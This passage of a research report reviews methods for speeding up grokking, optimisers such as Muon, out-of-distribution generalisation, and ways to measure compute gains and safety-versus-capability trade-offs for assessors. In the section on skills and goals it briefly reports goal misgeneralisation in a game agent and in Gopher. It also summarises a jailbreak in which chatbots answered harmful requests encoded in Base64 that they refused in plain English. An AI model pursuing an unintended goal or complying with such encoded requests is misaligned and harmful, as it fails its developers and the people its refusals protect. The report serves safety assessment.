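*Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes GrokTransfer, which changes a network's starting values and leaves the gradients alone. A network represents each input number by an embedding, a list of adjustable values. Xu and colleagues found that a network generalised at once if they supplied the numbers as positions on circles, but not if each number had only an arbitrary label. To get useful embeddings without knowing in advance what they should look like, they first trained a small, weak network and used its embeddings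 to initialise the large one. On addition modulo 113, the weak network had reached only 30 per cent test accuracy when they took its embeddings. Training both networks took 74 seconds, about a fifth of the 393 seconds needed to train the large one from scratch. The delay between fitting the training data and generalising was 46 epochs (passes through the training data), against 1,119 with Grokfast. Xu and colleagues point out that they studied only problems where grokking occurs.

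Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, blame the delay on unequal speeds. In their simplest example, one feature of the data varies a lot and another very little, with variance *ε*. Gradient descent quickly learns enough from the first feature to separate the training examples, but with large initial weights it needs on the order of 1/*ε* steps to get the second right. Dividing *ε* by ten makes the delay about ten times longer. Their remedy replaces each layer's gradient matrix *G* with:

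*G*′ = (*GG*ᵀ)^(−1/2) *G* = *UV*ᵀ

Here *U* and *V* hold the directions from the singular value decomposition *G* = *USV*ᵀ. The network now learns at the same speed in every direction, and it generalised after a few epochs on modular addition and multiplication. The main comparisons are with plain gradient descent, which is a weaker baseline than AdamW.

This formula is Muon's orthogonalisation, applied to the raw gradient instead of the momentum. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob acknowledge the resemblance and say that they reached the operation from a theory of grokking. For an assessor, this is the most worrying of the accelerators because developers of very large language models already use a close relative of the method, even though the paper is about toy problems. An assessor could have found this in an afternoon by searching the literature for the same operation under another name.

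### Muon and grokking

If orthogonalisation removes the delay, models trained with Muon should also grok early. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) reports that they do. Averaged over several arithmetic tasks, grokking occurred at epoch 103 with Muon and 153 with AdamW. The preprint is short and careless in places (it credits the original grokking paper to the wrong people), and it doesn't describe any search for AdamW's best learning rate.

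Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, repeated the comparison more carefully, with a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. Muon reached 95 per cent test accuracy after 1,856 steps on average and AdamW after 2,372. Orthogonalisation without Muon's scale factor took 1,744 steps, while the scale factor without orthogonalisation took 3,088, so the gain came from orthogonalisation. On subtraction, however, Muon was slower than AdamW, at 8,925 steps against 5,850, and at a higher learning rate the two were about level on addition.

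Wang also shows that a speed claim can easily mislead, because networks often reach the threshold and then fall back. Cutting the Newton–Schulz iteration from five passes to one moved the first crossing from step 1,750 to step 1,395, but six of eight runs later collapsed, some to 23 per cent accuracy. The one-pass version took 3,800 steps to reach the point after which accuracy stayed above 95 per cent, while ordinary Muon still took 1,750. Muon's own stability is less certain than these figures suggest, since in a separate set of runs at the same learning rate it did not stay above the threshold for good until step 4,744, compared with 6,044 for AdamW.

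The fast runs may also end with a different solution. In Wang's experiments, AdamW's embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies, as expected from the circle method, while Muon's remained spread out. With Grokfast, the final weights were about 16 times closer to their starting point than in the baseline. Safety researchers who speed up grokking to study it should therefore check that the fast run produces the mechanism they meant to study.

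### Delayed generalisation in language models

Grokfast's 50-fold speed-up came from shortening the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. In Lee and colleagues' baseline, about 99 per cent of the steps came after the network had fitted its data. A language model is trained on most of its text only once, so it has no such delay, at least overall. The 50-fold figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much compute Grokfast would save in training a language model. Grokfast might still help in some other way, but only a test on language could show that.

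There may be smaller delays within a run, however. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, an openly released language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low, then checked when the model began to answer related test questions correctly. For particular groups of texts and questions, correct answers came well after memorisation, and the delay was longer for groups that the model memorised later. They found no single moment when the whole model began to generalise.

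The study's design makes this result hard to interpret. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so the grouping itself partly produces the jump in each group's accuracy around that time. They also further trained each saved version of the model to follow instructions before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this extra training, rather than pretraining alone, could have produced the pattern, and that the study defined grokking from training loss without a proper validation set.

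Muckatira and colleagues tested grammar instead, in models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights. Each test item pairs a correct sentence with a slightly altered, incorrect version, and the model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability. They sorted the items by whether the crucial phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. A check with 1,000 random divisions of the items showed that the sizes of the two groups couldn't explain the lag.

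This is better evidence that a model can learn particular phrases before the general rule. But Muckatira and colleagues kept only rules with a measurable transition and dropped a sixth that showed no lag, so we can't infer how common such delays are. The gap is also milder than in grokking on arithmetic. Neither study tested a way to shorten the delays, so it remains open whether Grokfast or its rivals would do so in a language model.

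The answer could change if developers repeat their data more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking is becoming more relevant because high-quality human text is running out, and that longer training on the same text might eventually produce general solutions. This conjecture extrapolates from small arithmetic tasks. Still, a method that speeds up grokking would become valuable under those conditions, so anyone assessing one should test it on repeated text as well as on a single pass.

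### Training for new conditions

One approach to out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is to find features that stay predictive across several environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. If *R*ₑ is the loss in environment *e* and Φ is the network, the practical version of their method minimises:

Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + *λ* ‖∇_w *R*ₑ(*w*Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at *w* = 1

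The second term measures how much multiplying all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. It is zero only if the network's confidence is right there. The demonstration used coloured pictures of digits that the network had to sort into low and high. The digit's shape matched the label 75 per cent of the time in every environment. The colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test.

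A network that relies on colour should be 80 per cent confident in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. No single multiplier gives both, so the penalty stays above zero. A network that relies on shape should be 75 per cent confident everywhere, so its penalty is zero. The network trained the ordinary way relied on colour and got 17 per cent right in the test, while the one trained with the new method got 67 per cent, close to the 75 per cent that shape allows.

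Another approach looks for flat minima, places where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The hope is that a change in the data acts somewhat like a small change in the weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, minimise the worst loss within a distance *ρ* of the current weights:

min over *w* of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ρ* of *L*(*w* + *δ*) ]

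Two minima of a single weight might have losses of 100*x*² and *x*², where *x* is the distance from the minimum. The loss is zero at both minima, but the worst losses within a distance of *ρ* = 0.1 are 1 and 0.01, so the method steers training towards the flatter one. In practice it takes a small step uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This requires two gradients per step, so a method that improves generalisation can roughly double the computation needed for training.

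### DomainBed and later tests

Many specialised methods followed, each with a comparison that favoured it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them on equal terms. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven collections of images divided into domains. One collection has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. No specialised method beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

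The size of the gain depended heavily on how researchers chose their settings. On DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation was about ten points better than ordinary training when researchers could use data from the test domain to choose settings, but less than one point better when they could use only the training domains. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer facing truly new conditions, who has no test data to consult.

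DomainBed is now six years old, and some later methods have done better on it. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged a network's weights over many training steps to find a flatter region of the loss surface, and beat the best earlier results by an average of 1.6 points across five of the image collections. Flatness is a doubtful explanation for the gain, however. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) compared many networks and found that in several cases the sharper ones had lower error on OOD data.

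Larger pretrained models have since raised scores considerably, but an image that is new to the final round of training may resemble something the model saw in pretraining. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) separated these cases in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* Recent methods did very well on test images that pretraining had already taught the model to match with their labels, but every method tested struggled on the rest. An OOD gain may therefore reflect wider pretraining more than the training method being assessed. For a large language model, it is often hard to tell which data are new.

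### Muon's features

General-purpose optimisers can also affect performance under new conditions. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image classifiers and two language models, with 11 to 354 million weights, and tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser. Then they added noise, blur and simulated weather to the images and typing errors to the text. Muon gave the best average result for all four models, with the clearest advantage in transformers. In the one convolutional network, an older design for images, plain gradient descent did slightly better than Muon on blur and digital distortions.

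Ruan and colleagues also tested the features on new tasks. They froze the image networks and trained only a simple classifier on top to identify satellite pictures, food, flowers and cars. Muon's features matched or beat the others in all eight combinations of network and task. The language models trained with Muon also predicted text better after further training on three instruction datasets, although that training always used Adam. Muon's representations were more varied. On one measure of how many independent directions the representations span, the smaller language model scored 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

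It is less clear that Muon improves generalisation separately from convergence. Ruan and colleagues gave every optimiser the same training budget, which lets a faster optimiser get further. The Muon networks may have coped better with typing errors only because they were already better language models. Ruan and colleagues prove that Muon separates the classes by a wider margin than Adam at equal loss, but only for a one-layer classifier under simplified assumptions. An assessor could test for a separate effect in real networks by stopping each run when it reaches the same loss on clean data and then damaging the inputs.

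If Muon kept its advantage in that test, it would have a second gain that comparing training speed would not reveal. This gain could be good for safety, since robustness is one of the aims of safety research, but that depends on what the network carries over to the new conditions.

### Skills and goals

A system's skills can generalise to a new situation while it pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

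This can happen even when the developers reward exactly the behaviour they want. The agent earned its reward for taking the coin, but going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level. Invariant risk minimisation would not have helped, because the right-hand end predicted reward as reliably as the coin did in all of them. The developers needed levels in which the coin was somewhere other than the right-hand end.

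Language models show similar failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask at least one question.

In a more serious case, chatbots' ability to understand requests extended further than their tendency to refuse harmful ones. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes how models receive safety training on a much narrower range of text than they learn from in pretraining. The chatbots of the time could read Base64, a simple code for representing data as letters and digits, and they sometimes answered harmful requests written in it that they refused in plain English.

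A method that improves OOD generalisation could therefore help or harm in such cases. It might extend the refusals to coded requests, or it might only make the model better at understanding them. An assessor can't use accuracy on damaged photographs to distinguish these outcomes, because naming the object is both the skill and the goal. The assessor needs tests that score skill and goal separately. In CoinRun, these would count how often the agent gets past the obstacles and how often it takes a coin that isn't at the end. If a new method raises the first figure on unfamiliar levels from 60 to 90 per cent and leaves the second at 30 per cent, the agent has become more capable in new conditions but no more likely to do what its developers wanted.

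## Measuring the gain with tuned baselines and at several scales

The size of a gain depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Published results for Muon range from slightly worse than AdamW to twice as fast, even though researchers are testing nearly the same optimiser. To get a reliable figure, an assessor first chooses which resource to count, then tunes the baseline as thoroughly as the new method, compares only finished runs, repeats the comparison at several model sizes and amounts of data, and only then extrapolates to larger models.

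### Tokens, compute or hours

A new optimiser with slower steps may need less data but take more time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, found this trade-off on language tasks but not on photographs. On a single A100 chip, they trained two language models, with 18 and 34 million weights, and a small image classifier on two versions of a photograph collection. They tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimiser on each task, then ran the best combination five times from different random starting points. Given equal data, Muon beat AdamW on all four tasks, with an average loss over the run that was 3 to 4 per cent lower on language and 17 to 22 per cent lower on photographs. Given equal time, Muon kept its lead on photographs, but AdamW was ahead on language, by 7 per cent for the smaller model and 3 per cent for the larger.

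AdamW was faster because Muon's updates took up more than half of the training time in the language runs, compared with about 9 per cent for AdamW's. Each step processed only 4,096 tokens, so by the earlier estimate of 5*m*/*B*, orthogonalisation can add 31 to 47 per cent to a step's arithmetic, against 0.7 per cent for the much larger batches in the NanoGPT contest. The unoptimised reference code probably slowed Muon further. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their timings to larger models.

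Compute is usually the best measure of whether a method could matter to large developers, as long as it includes the optimiser's own arithmetic. Token counts are an acceptable substitute when that arithmetic is small. Training time on a prototype can easily understate a gain, because others may soon write faster code. In one of Akhtar and colleagues' language tests, reducing the Newton–Schulz iteration from five passes to three cut training time by 22 per cent and worsened the average loss by less than 1 per cent.

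### Tuning the baseline

Researchers choose a training run's settings in advance, such as the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and length of the warm-up (an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero). Poor settings slow down any optimiser. If researchers tune a new method carefully but copy AdamW's settings from an older paper, much of the apparent gain may come from the tuning.

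Many papers on optimisers take AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. In the benchmark *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million weights by changing only the learning rate in this recipe. Several of the papers that used the recipe as a baseline had claimed a twofold gain for their own optimiser.

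Giving both methods the same settings can still favour one of them. For example, the best weight decay is about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser that uses only the sign of its averaged gradients.

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured how much a shared setting can distort a comparison between methods. It compared ordinary Muon, with a constant weight decay coefficient, to a variant that reduces the coefficient as the learning rate falls. At one shared setting, ordinary Muon needed 1.52 times as much compute as the variant to reach the same loss. But that setting shrank the weights too quickly for both methods, especially ordinary Muon. The best product of learning rate and weight decay was about 0.19 times the shared value for ordinary Muon and 0.26 times for the variant. When Xin tuned each method separately, the gain fell to 1.03 times. The models had only 1.9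 million active weights, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimiser with the same procedure. For each one, they started near the settings its inventors had recommended, changed one setting at a time, and kept a change if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, stopping when no single change helped. In one search for AdamW, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.263. The procedure can miss an improvement that requires changing two settings together. Learning rate and weight decay are the most likely pair, because their product determines how fast the weights shrink, so Xin varied them together.

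An equal tuning budget can also put the new method at a disadvantage. When Akhtar and colleagues picked one combination of settings at random, the average loss was 7.5 per cent worse than the best for AdamW and 13.7 per cent worse for Muon. When they took the best of ten combinations, the gaps fell to 0.1 and 0.7 per cent. An assessor who runs only two or three trials for each optimiser may therefore underrate one that is sensitive to its settings.

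### Finished runs

Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. A copy of the model saved halfway through a long run hasn't yet had this drop, so it looks worse than the model from a finished run half as long. The size of the drop differs between optimisers. Wen and colleagues found that two loss curves could cross several times while the learning rate fell, so the optimiser that led at the halfway point could finish behind. A poorly chosen weight decay may also make the loss fall faster at first and then level off at too high a value.

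An assessor comparing two optimisers at 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens needs three separate runs of each, with the learning rate falling to its final value in every run. Taking all three results from a single long run of each optimiser uses much less compute but can reverse the ranking.

### The benchmark by Wen and colleagues

The best optimiser may also depend on how much training data a model receives for its size. The Chinchilla ratio is the amount of training data divided by the amount that makes the best use of a given compute budget, which is about 20 tokens per weight. A model with 1.2 billion weights trains on 24 billion tokens at a ratio of 1 and about 190 billion at a ratio of 8. Developers often use ratios well above 1 because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

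Wen and colleagues tested eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 130, 300 and 520 million weights at ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8. After full searches at six of these twelve combinations, they knew which settings needed to change with scale and searched only those at the other six. Even this was too expensive for models with 1.2 billion weights. There they predicted each setting from the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*, with a fitted formula:

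*h*(*N*, *D*) = *αN*^(−*A*) *D*^(−*B*) + *β*

To check the predicted settings, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion weights and a ratio of 1. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found.

To turn a difference in loss into a speed-up, they fitted a curve for AdamW at each model size and calculated how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimiser. For example, if AdamW's loss follows 2.8 + 0.5*D*^(−0.3), with *D* in billions of tokens, its loss at 10 billion tokens is 3.051. If a new optimiser reaches 3.030 with the same data, AdamW would need 13.3 billion tokens to match it, so the speed-up is 1.33. A difference in loss of only 0.02 can correspond to a third more data.

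No optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, including Muon, treat the weights as matrices. Their speedup over AdamW grew with the amount of data but shrank as the models got larger, from about 1.4 times for the smallest models to roughly 1.3 for the middle sizes and only 1.1 at 1.2 billion weights. Muon was the best choice at low Chinchilla ratios, but SOAP and Kron, two related optimisers that are slower to compute, overtook it at a ratio of 8.

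At 1.2 billion weights, Muon also had no clear advantage over NAdamW, which differs from AdamW only in a small change to the momentum. Muon's lower loss did not produce better test scores. At a ratio of 8, AdamW averaged 67.2 per cent over ten tests of reasoning and knowledge, and Muon averaged 67.0. A speed-up of 1.1 times is probably too small to show up in such tests.

### Conflicting results for Muon

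These figures are far below the twofold gain that Liu and colleagues at Moonshot reported. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) still repeats the twofold figure. Wen and colleagues note that Moonshot ran its scaling experiments only at a Chinchilla ratio of 1, and they criticise its use of intermediate checkpoints.

Mehta and colleagues also report that Muon needed only 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's compute, with models of up to about 200 million weights. They recommend one learning rate for each model size, not one for each optimiser. They also say their result agrees with an earlier study by the company Essential AI, but they summarise that study as finding a saving of 10 to 15 per cent in tokens. Such a saving is a speed-up of 1.1 to 1.2, much closer to Wen and colleagues' result than to a factor of two.

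In a second large benchmark, different optimisers performed best. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models. At 720 million weights, the best optimisers were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, much slower running average to AdamW, and MARS, which is designed to reduce noise in the gradients. Both beat Muon. The ranking also changed with the length of the run. For the 124-million-weight model with small batches, Moonshot's version of Muon was best after 1 billion tokens, but in longer runs AdEMAMix led and AdamW moved up to second.

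Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. The most thoroughly tuned runs in the other benchmark used batches of roughly 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while their own used at least 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisier, which should favour optimisers that average out noise. This explanation fits the AdEMAMix results reasonably well but not the MARS results, because Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved with larger ones.

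Batch size also can't explain the results at 720 million weights, where Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute these results to learning rates. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models, while Wen and colleagues generally found 0.004 to 0.008 best at 520 million weights. The learning-rate explanation seems more convincing, though neither group has rerun the other's experiment with its own settings. An assessor should therefore test at least two batch sizes, one of them close to what large developers use.

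### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) puts such results on a common scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function *f*(*C*) such that the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old one with compute *C*. If *f*(*C*) is 2 at some budget *C*, the new method needs half that compute to match the old one.

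A formula for *f* follows from the way loss falls as compute grows. Text is partly unpredictable, so there is a floor that no model's loss can go below. The part above this floor, the reducible loss, roughly follows a power law. Write it for the two methods as:

old: *L* = *aC*^(−*b*)

new: *L* = *a*′*C*^(−*b*′)

Now give the new method *C*/*f* and set the two losses equal:

*a*′(*C*/*f*)^(−*b*′) = *aC*^(−*b*)

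Dividing by *a*′ and raising both sides to the power −1/*b*′ gives:

*C*/*f* = (*a*/*a*′)^(−1/*b*′) · *C*^(*b*/*b*′)

Solving for *f*:

*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*a*′)^(1/*b*′) · *C*^(1 − *b*/*b*′)

If the exponents *b* and *b*′ are equal, the last factor is *C*⁰ = 1 and the gain is the same at every budget. If *b*′ is larger than *b*, the new method's loss falls more steeply and the gain grows with compute. With *b* = 0.05 and *b*′ = 0.0525, the last factor is *C*^0.0476, which grows by a factor of about 1.4 when compute rises a thousandfold. The table shows what happens to an initial gain of 1.4 for three values of *b*′.

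| Compute relative to the test | *b*′ = 0.0475 | *b*′ = 0.05 | *b*′ = 0.0525 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.40 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 2.70 |

After a thousandfold increase in scale, a 5 per cent difference in the exponent is the difference between a useless method and one that is nearly twice as fast. Researchers can't measure exponents that precisely from two or three small models.

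The small exponents also magnify errors in the loss. With equal exponents of 0.05, lowering *a*′ by 2 per cent gives a gain of (1/0.98)²⁰, or about 1.5. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, use a simpler approximation, in which a 2 per cent change in loss means a 40 per cent change in estimated compute. A modest tuning error can therefore create or hide the entire advantage of the best known optimisers.

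### Does Muon's gain change with scale?

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the gain shrinks with scale. It fell from 1.4 at 130 million weights to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. Model size and data each grew about ninefold over that range, so compute rose about 85-fold. If the gain kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 1, meaning no improvement, at around 3 billion weights. Their own fit predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights and a Chinchilla ratio of 1.

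Qiu and colleagues suspected that the decline came from the settings. They scaled each layer's learning rate according to its dimensions, with a different rule for each optimiser, and reduced weight decay in proportion to the model's width. Muon's gain then stayed at about 1.4 as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they used a learning-rate scaling rule suited to AdamW instead, Muon's gain at the largest size fell below 1.1.

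That is close to what Wen and colleagues measured, and it points to a possible weakness in their study. At 1.2 billion weights, they ran a full search to check their predicted settings for AdamW but not for Muon. Qiu and colleagues' study also has gaps, because it covered only a ratio of 1 and did not count the optimiser's own arithmetic as compute. Still, it gives a good reason to doubt that Muon's advantage disappears.

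Results from much larger models support this doubt. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company Nvidia, compared the optimisers on models with 8 to 72 billion weights, using datasets of one and three trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently outperformed AdamW. Wen and colleagues' prediction for 7 billion weights therefore looks too pessimistic, although the two studies' runs differed in length and batch size. Khona and colleagues transferred learning rates between optimisers by matching the typical size of their updates, so the advantage over AdamW is more certain than the exact speed-up.

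*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) suggests that the gain is constant across scales. AdamW, Muon and a new variant of Muon had almost identical fitted exponents, at about 0.05. At one target loss, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.49 to 1.63. That interval comes from repeatedly resampling the measured points and refitting the curves, so it reflects scatter among those points. It doesn't account for the possibility that AdamW was poorly tuned, so the true uncertainty is wider.

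There is also some theoretical evidence that the gain grows with model size. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a very simple network in which only the last layer learns. They used artificial data with statistics somewhat like those of language, and stand-ins for the two optimizers. The loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.31 for the Muon stand-in and 0.16 for the AdamW stand-in. If anything close to this held for real language models, Muon's advantage would become enormous as models grew, which nobody has seen. The stand-ins lack momentum, the network can't learn its own features, and the exponents describe how loss changes with the number of weights, not with compute. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect transfers to large models.

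The most plausible estimate for Muon's gain over a well-tuned AdamW is a roughly constant 1.1 to 1.5. At that gain, a developer spending $100 million on a run would save about $9 million to $33 million.

### Large changes and combined methods

Some methods become more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, the transformer's gain grows as *C*^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The measured gain rose from 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5, which takes much more compute to reach. By contrast, the gain from replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW hardly changed with scale.

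The other scale-dependent change was a better way to divide compute between weights and data. An earlier rule put most additional compute into larger models, while the Chinchilla rule increases weights and data in equal proportion. The change required no new optimiser or architecture, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

They estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold at those budgets, relative to an LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts equally. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used models with fewer than 30 million weights and budgets tens of thousands of times smaller than those of 2023. When they changed the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 per cent in either direction,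 while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two changes still made up most of the gain, so their share is more reliable than the total.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether the gains from separate improvements multiply when combined. In an ablation experiment, they removed modern components one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million weights. The gains were 1.17 for a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer), 1.44 for a better way to encode word positions, 1.67 for AdamW over plain gradient descent, and up to 1.87 for changes to normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. Multiplying these gains and the gain from replacing the LSTM predicted a total of 21.7, but the modern transformer's actual advantage over the LSTM was 7.9.

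One likely reason is that the components of a modern network suit each other, so removing one can do more damage than its absence did in the older network, where the other components also differed. But the size of the discrepancy is uncertain. For four changes within the transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 3.55, while fitted curves gave 1.33 and individual training runs gave 2.7.

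An assessor shouldn't multiply a new method's gain by the gains already in a developer's system. If a method is 1.4 times faster than AdamW in a plain transformer, a useful next test is to add it to the best public training recipe and measure the remaining speedup. For a new optimiser, that recipe should include Muon as well as AdamW, because a developer who already uses Muon gains little from an optimiser that only matches it.

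### Signs of a false gain and of a missed one

A reported gain is probably false or exaggerated if:

- the baseline's settings come from an older paper, or both methods share settings that suit only one of them;
- a simple alternative, such as plain momentum or NAdamW, does as well as the new method;
- the comparison uses unfinished runs or one short training length;
- the count omits the new method's extra compute, such as the cost of training an auxiliary network;
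- repeated runs with different random starting points vary by as much as the claimed difference in loss;
- the gain shrinks steadily as the baseline gets more tuning.

A small test can also miss a real gain. This is more likely if:

- the new method had only a few trials, or used settings that researchers had chosen for AdamW;
- the test used small batches, since Khona and colleagues found that AdamW's performance deteriorated with very large ones while Muon and SOAP remained effective at up to 100 million tokens per batch;
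- slow prototype code, which others could improve, cancels a clear saving in tokens;
- the advantage is tiny but consistent, and grows with model size.

Xin's experiment shows that the same method can produce both a false gain and a missed one. Tuning removed about 90 per cent of the variant's advantage at the smallest size, but the variant still did better in all four pairs of runs. As the models grew from 1.9 to 15 million active weights, the tuned advantage rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the text is divided into tokens. The trend has only three points, and the two larger sizes had one run per setting. Using settings predicted from the smaller models would have raised the loss at the largest size by up to 0.002 bits per byte, a large fraction of the advantage.

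In principle, a method can even look harmful in a small test and help at larger scales. If its gain is 0.9 at the tested size and the exponents are again 0.05 and 0.0525, the gain reaches 1.25 after a thousandfold increase in compute. An assessor who finds no gain at one size has therefore not ruled out a gain at larger sizes. Testing at two further sizes, each with about ten times the compute of the last, would at least show whether the gain is rising or falling.

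## Comparing the gain in safety with the gain in general capability

A method can raise a safety score by making a model safer or by making it more capable in general. To separate these effects, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much the method improves a chosen safety metric, such as accuracy under attack, and how it affects correlates of general capability. These correlates include reward in Atari games and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a language model, they might include tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge. Both measurements compare a model trained with the method to one trained without it.

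Hendrycks and Mazeika plot safety on the vertical axis and capability on the horizontal axis. Model B from their three-model comparison lies directly above the starting model A because it is safer but equally capable, while C lies above A and to the right because it is both safer and more capable. The trend among ordinary models shows how much of C's safety gain to expect from its capability alone.

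Their real example is anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike its training data. The usual metric, AUROC, is the chance that the detector gives a random anomaly a higher score than a random normal input, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Among ordinary image classifiers, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also detect anomalies better. A method that raised accuracy moved a classifier along this trend and made it no safer than its higher accuracy would predict. But detection can improve with little change in accuracy, which moves a classifier above the trend.

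Judging whether a method made differential progress requires a reliable estimate of how safety rises with capability in ordinary models. Suppose a method adds 4 points of capability and 2.5 of safety, and the estimated trend is between 0.25 and 0.75 points of safety per point of capability. The expected safety gain is then between 1 and 3 points, so the method may have made 1.5 points of differential progress or fallen half a point short of the expected gain.

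### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire of 15 items for authors of safety papers ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Six of the items concern capability externalities. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and describe one way in which it could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks. They then tick a box for each of these statements that applies:

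- the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study;
- it helps with general goals, a long list that includes efficiency, scalability, optimisation, reasoning and planning;
- in people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in question;
- the work improves safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities.

A faster optimiser gets a tick for general goals, since efficiency and optimisation are both on the list. A method for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation probably gets one too, under prediction or classification. No single answer is meant to be decisive, though, and a tick doesn't record the size of an effect. An optimiser that saves 2 per cent of compute gets the same tick as one that saves half.

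One completed sheet covers adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. Because the method lowers accuracy on normal images and makes training considerably more expensive, the sheet presents it as clearly improving the balance between safety and general capability. The box for competitive pressures is ticked because developers may not want to accept these drawbacks. Under the question about hastening capabilities, the sheet mentions that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models overall, but it leaves the capability boxes empty on the grounds that this was a one-off improvement and not part of the original paper. That is too lenient for an assessor worried about transfer, who needs to know what other people could do with the method.

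### Which safety tests mostly measure capability

A questionnaire depends on its authors' judgement, and plausible arguments about what a test measures are often wrong. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) therefore checked dozens of safety tests against data. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress in safety.

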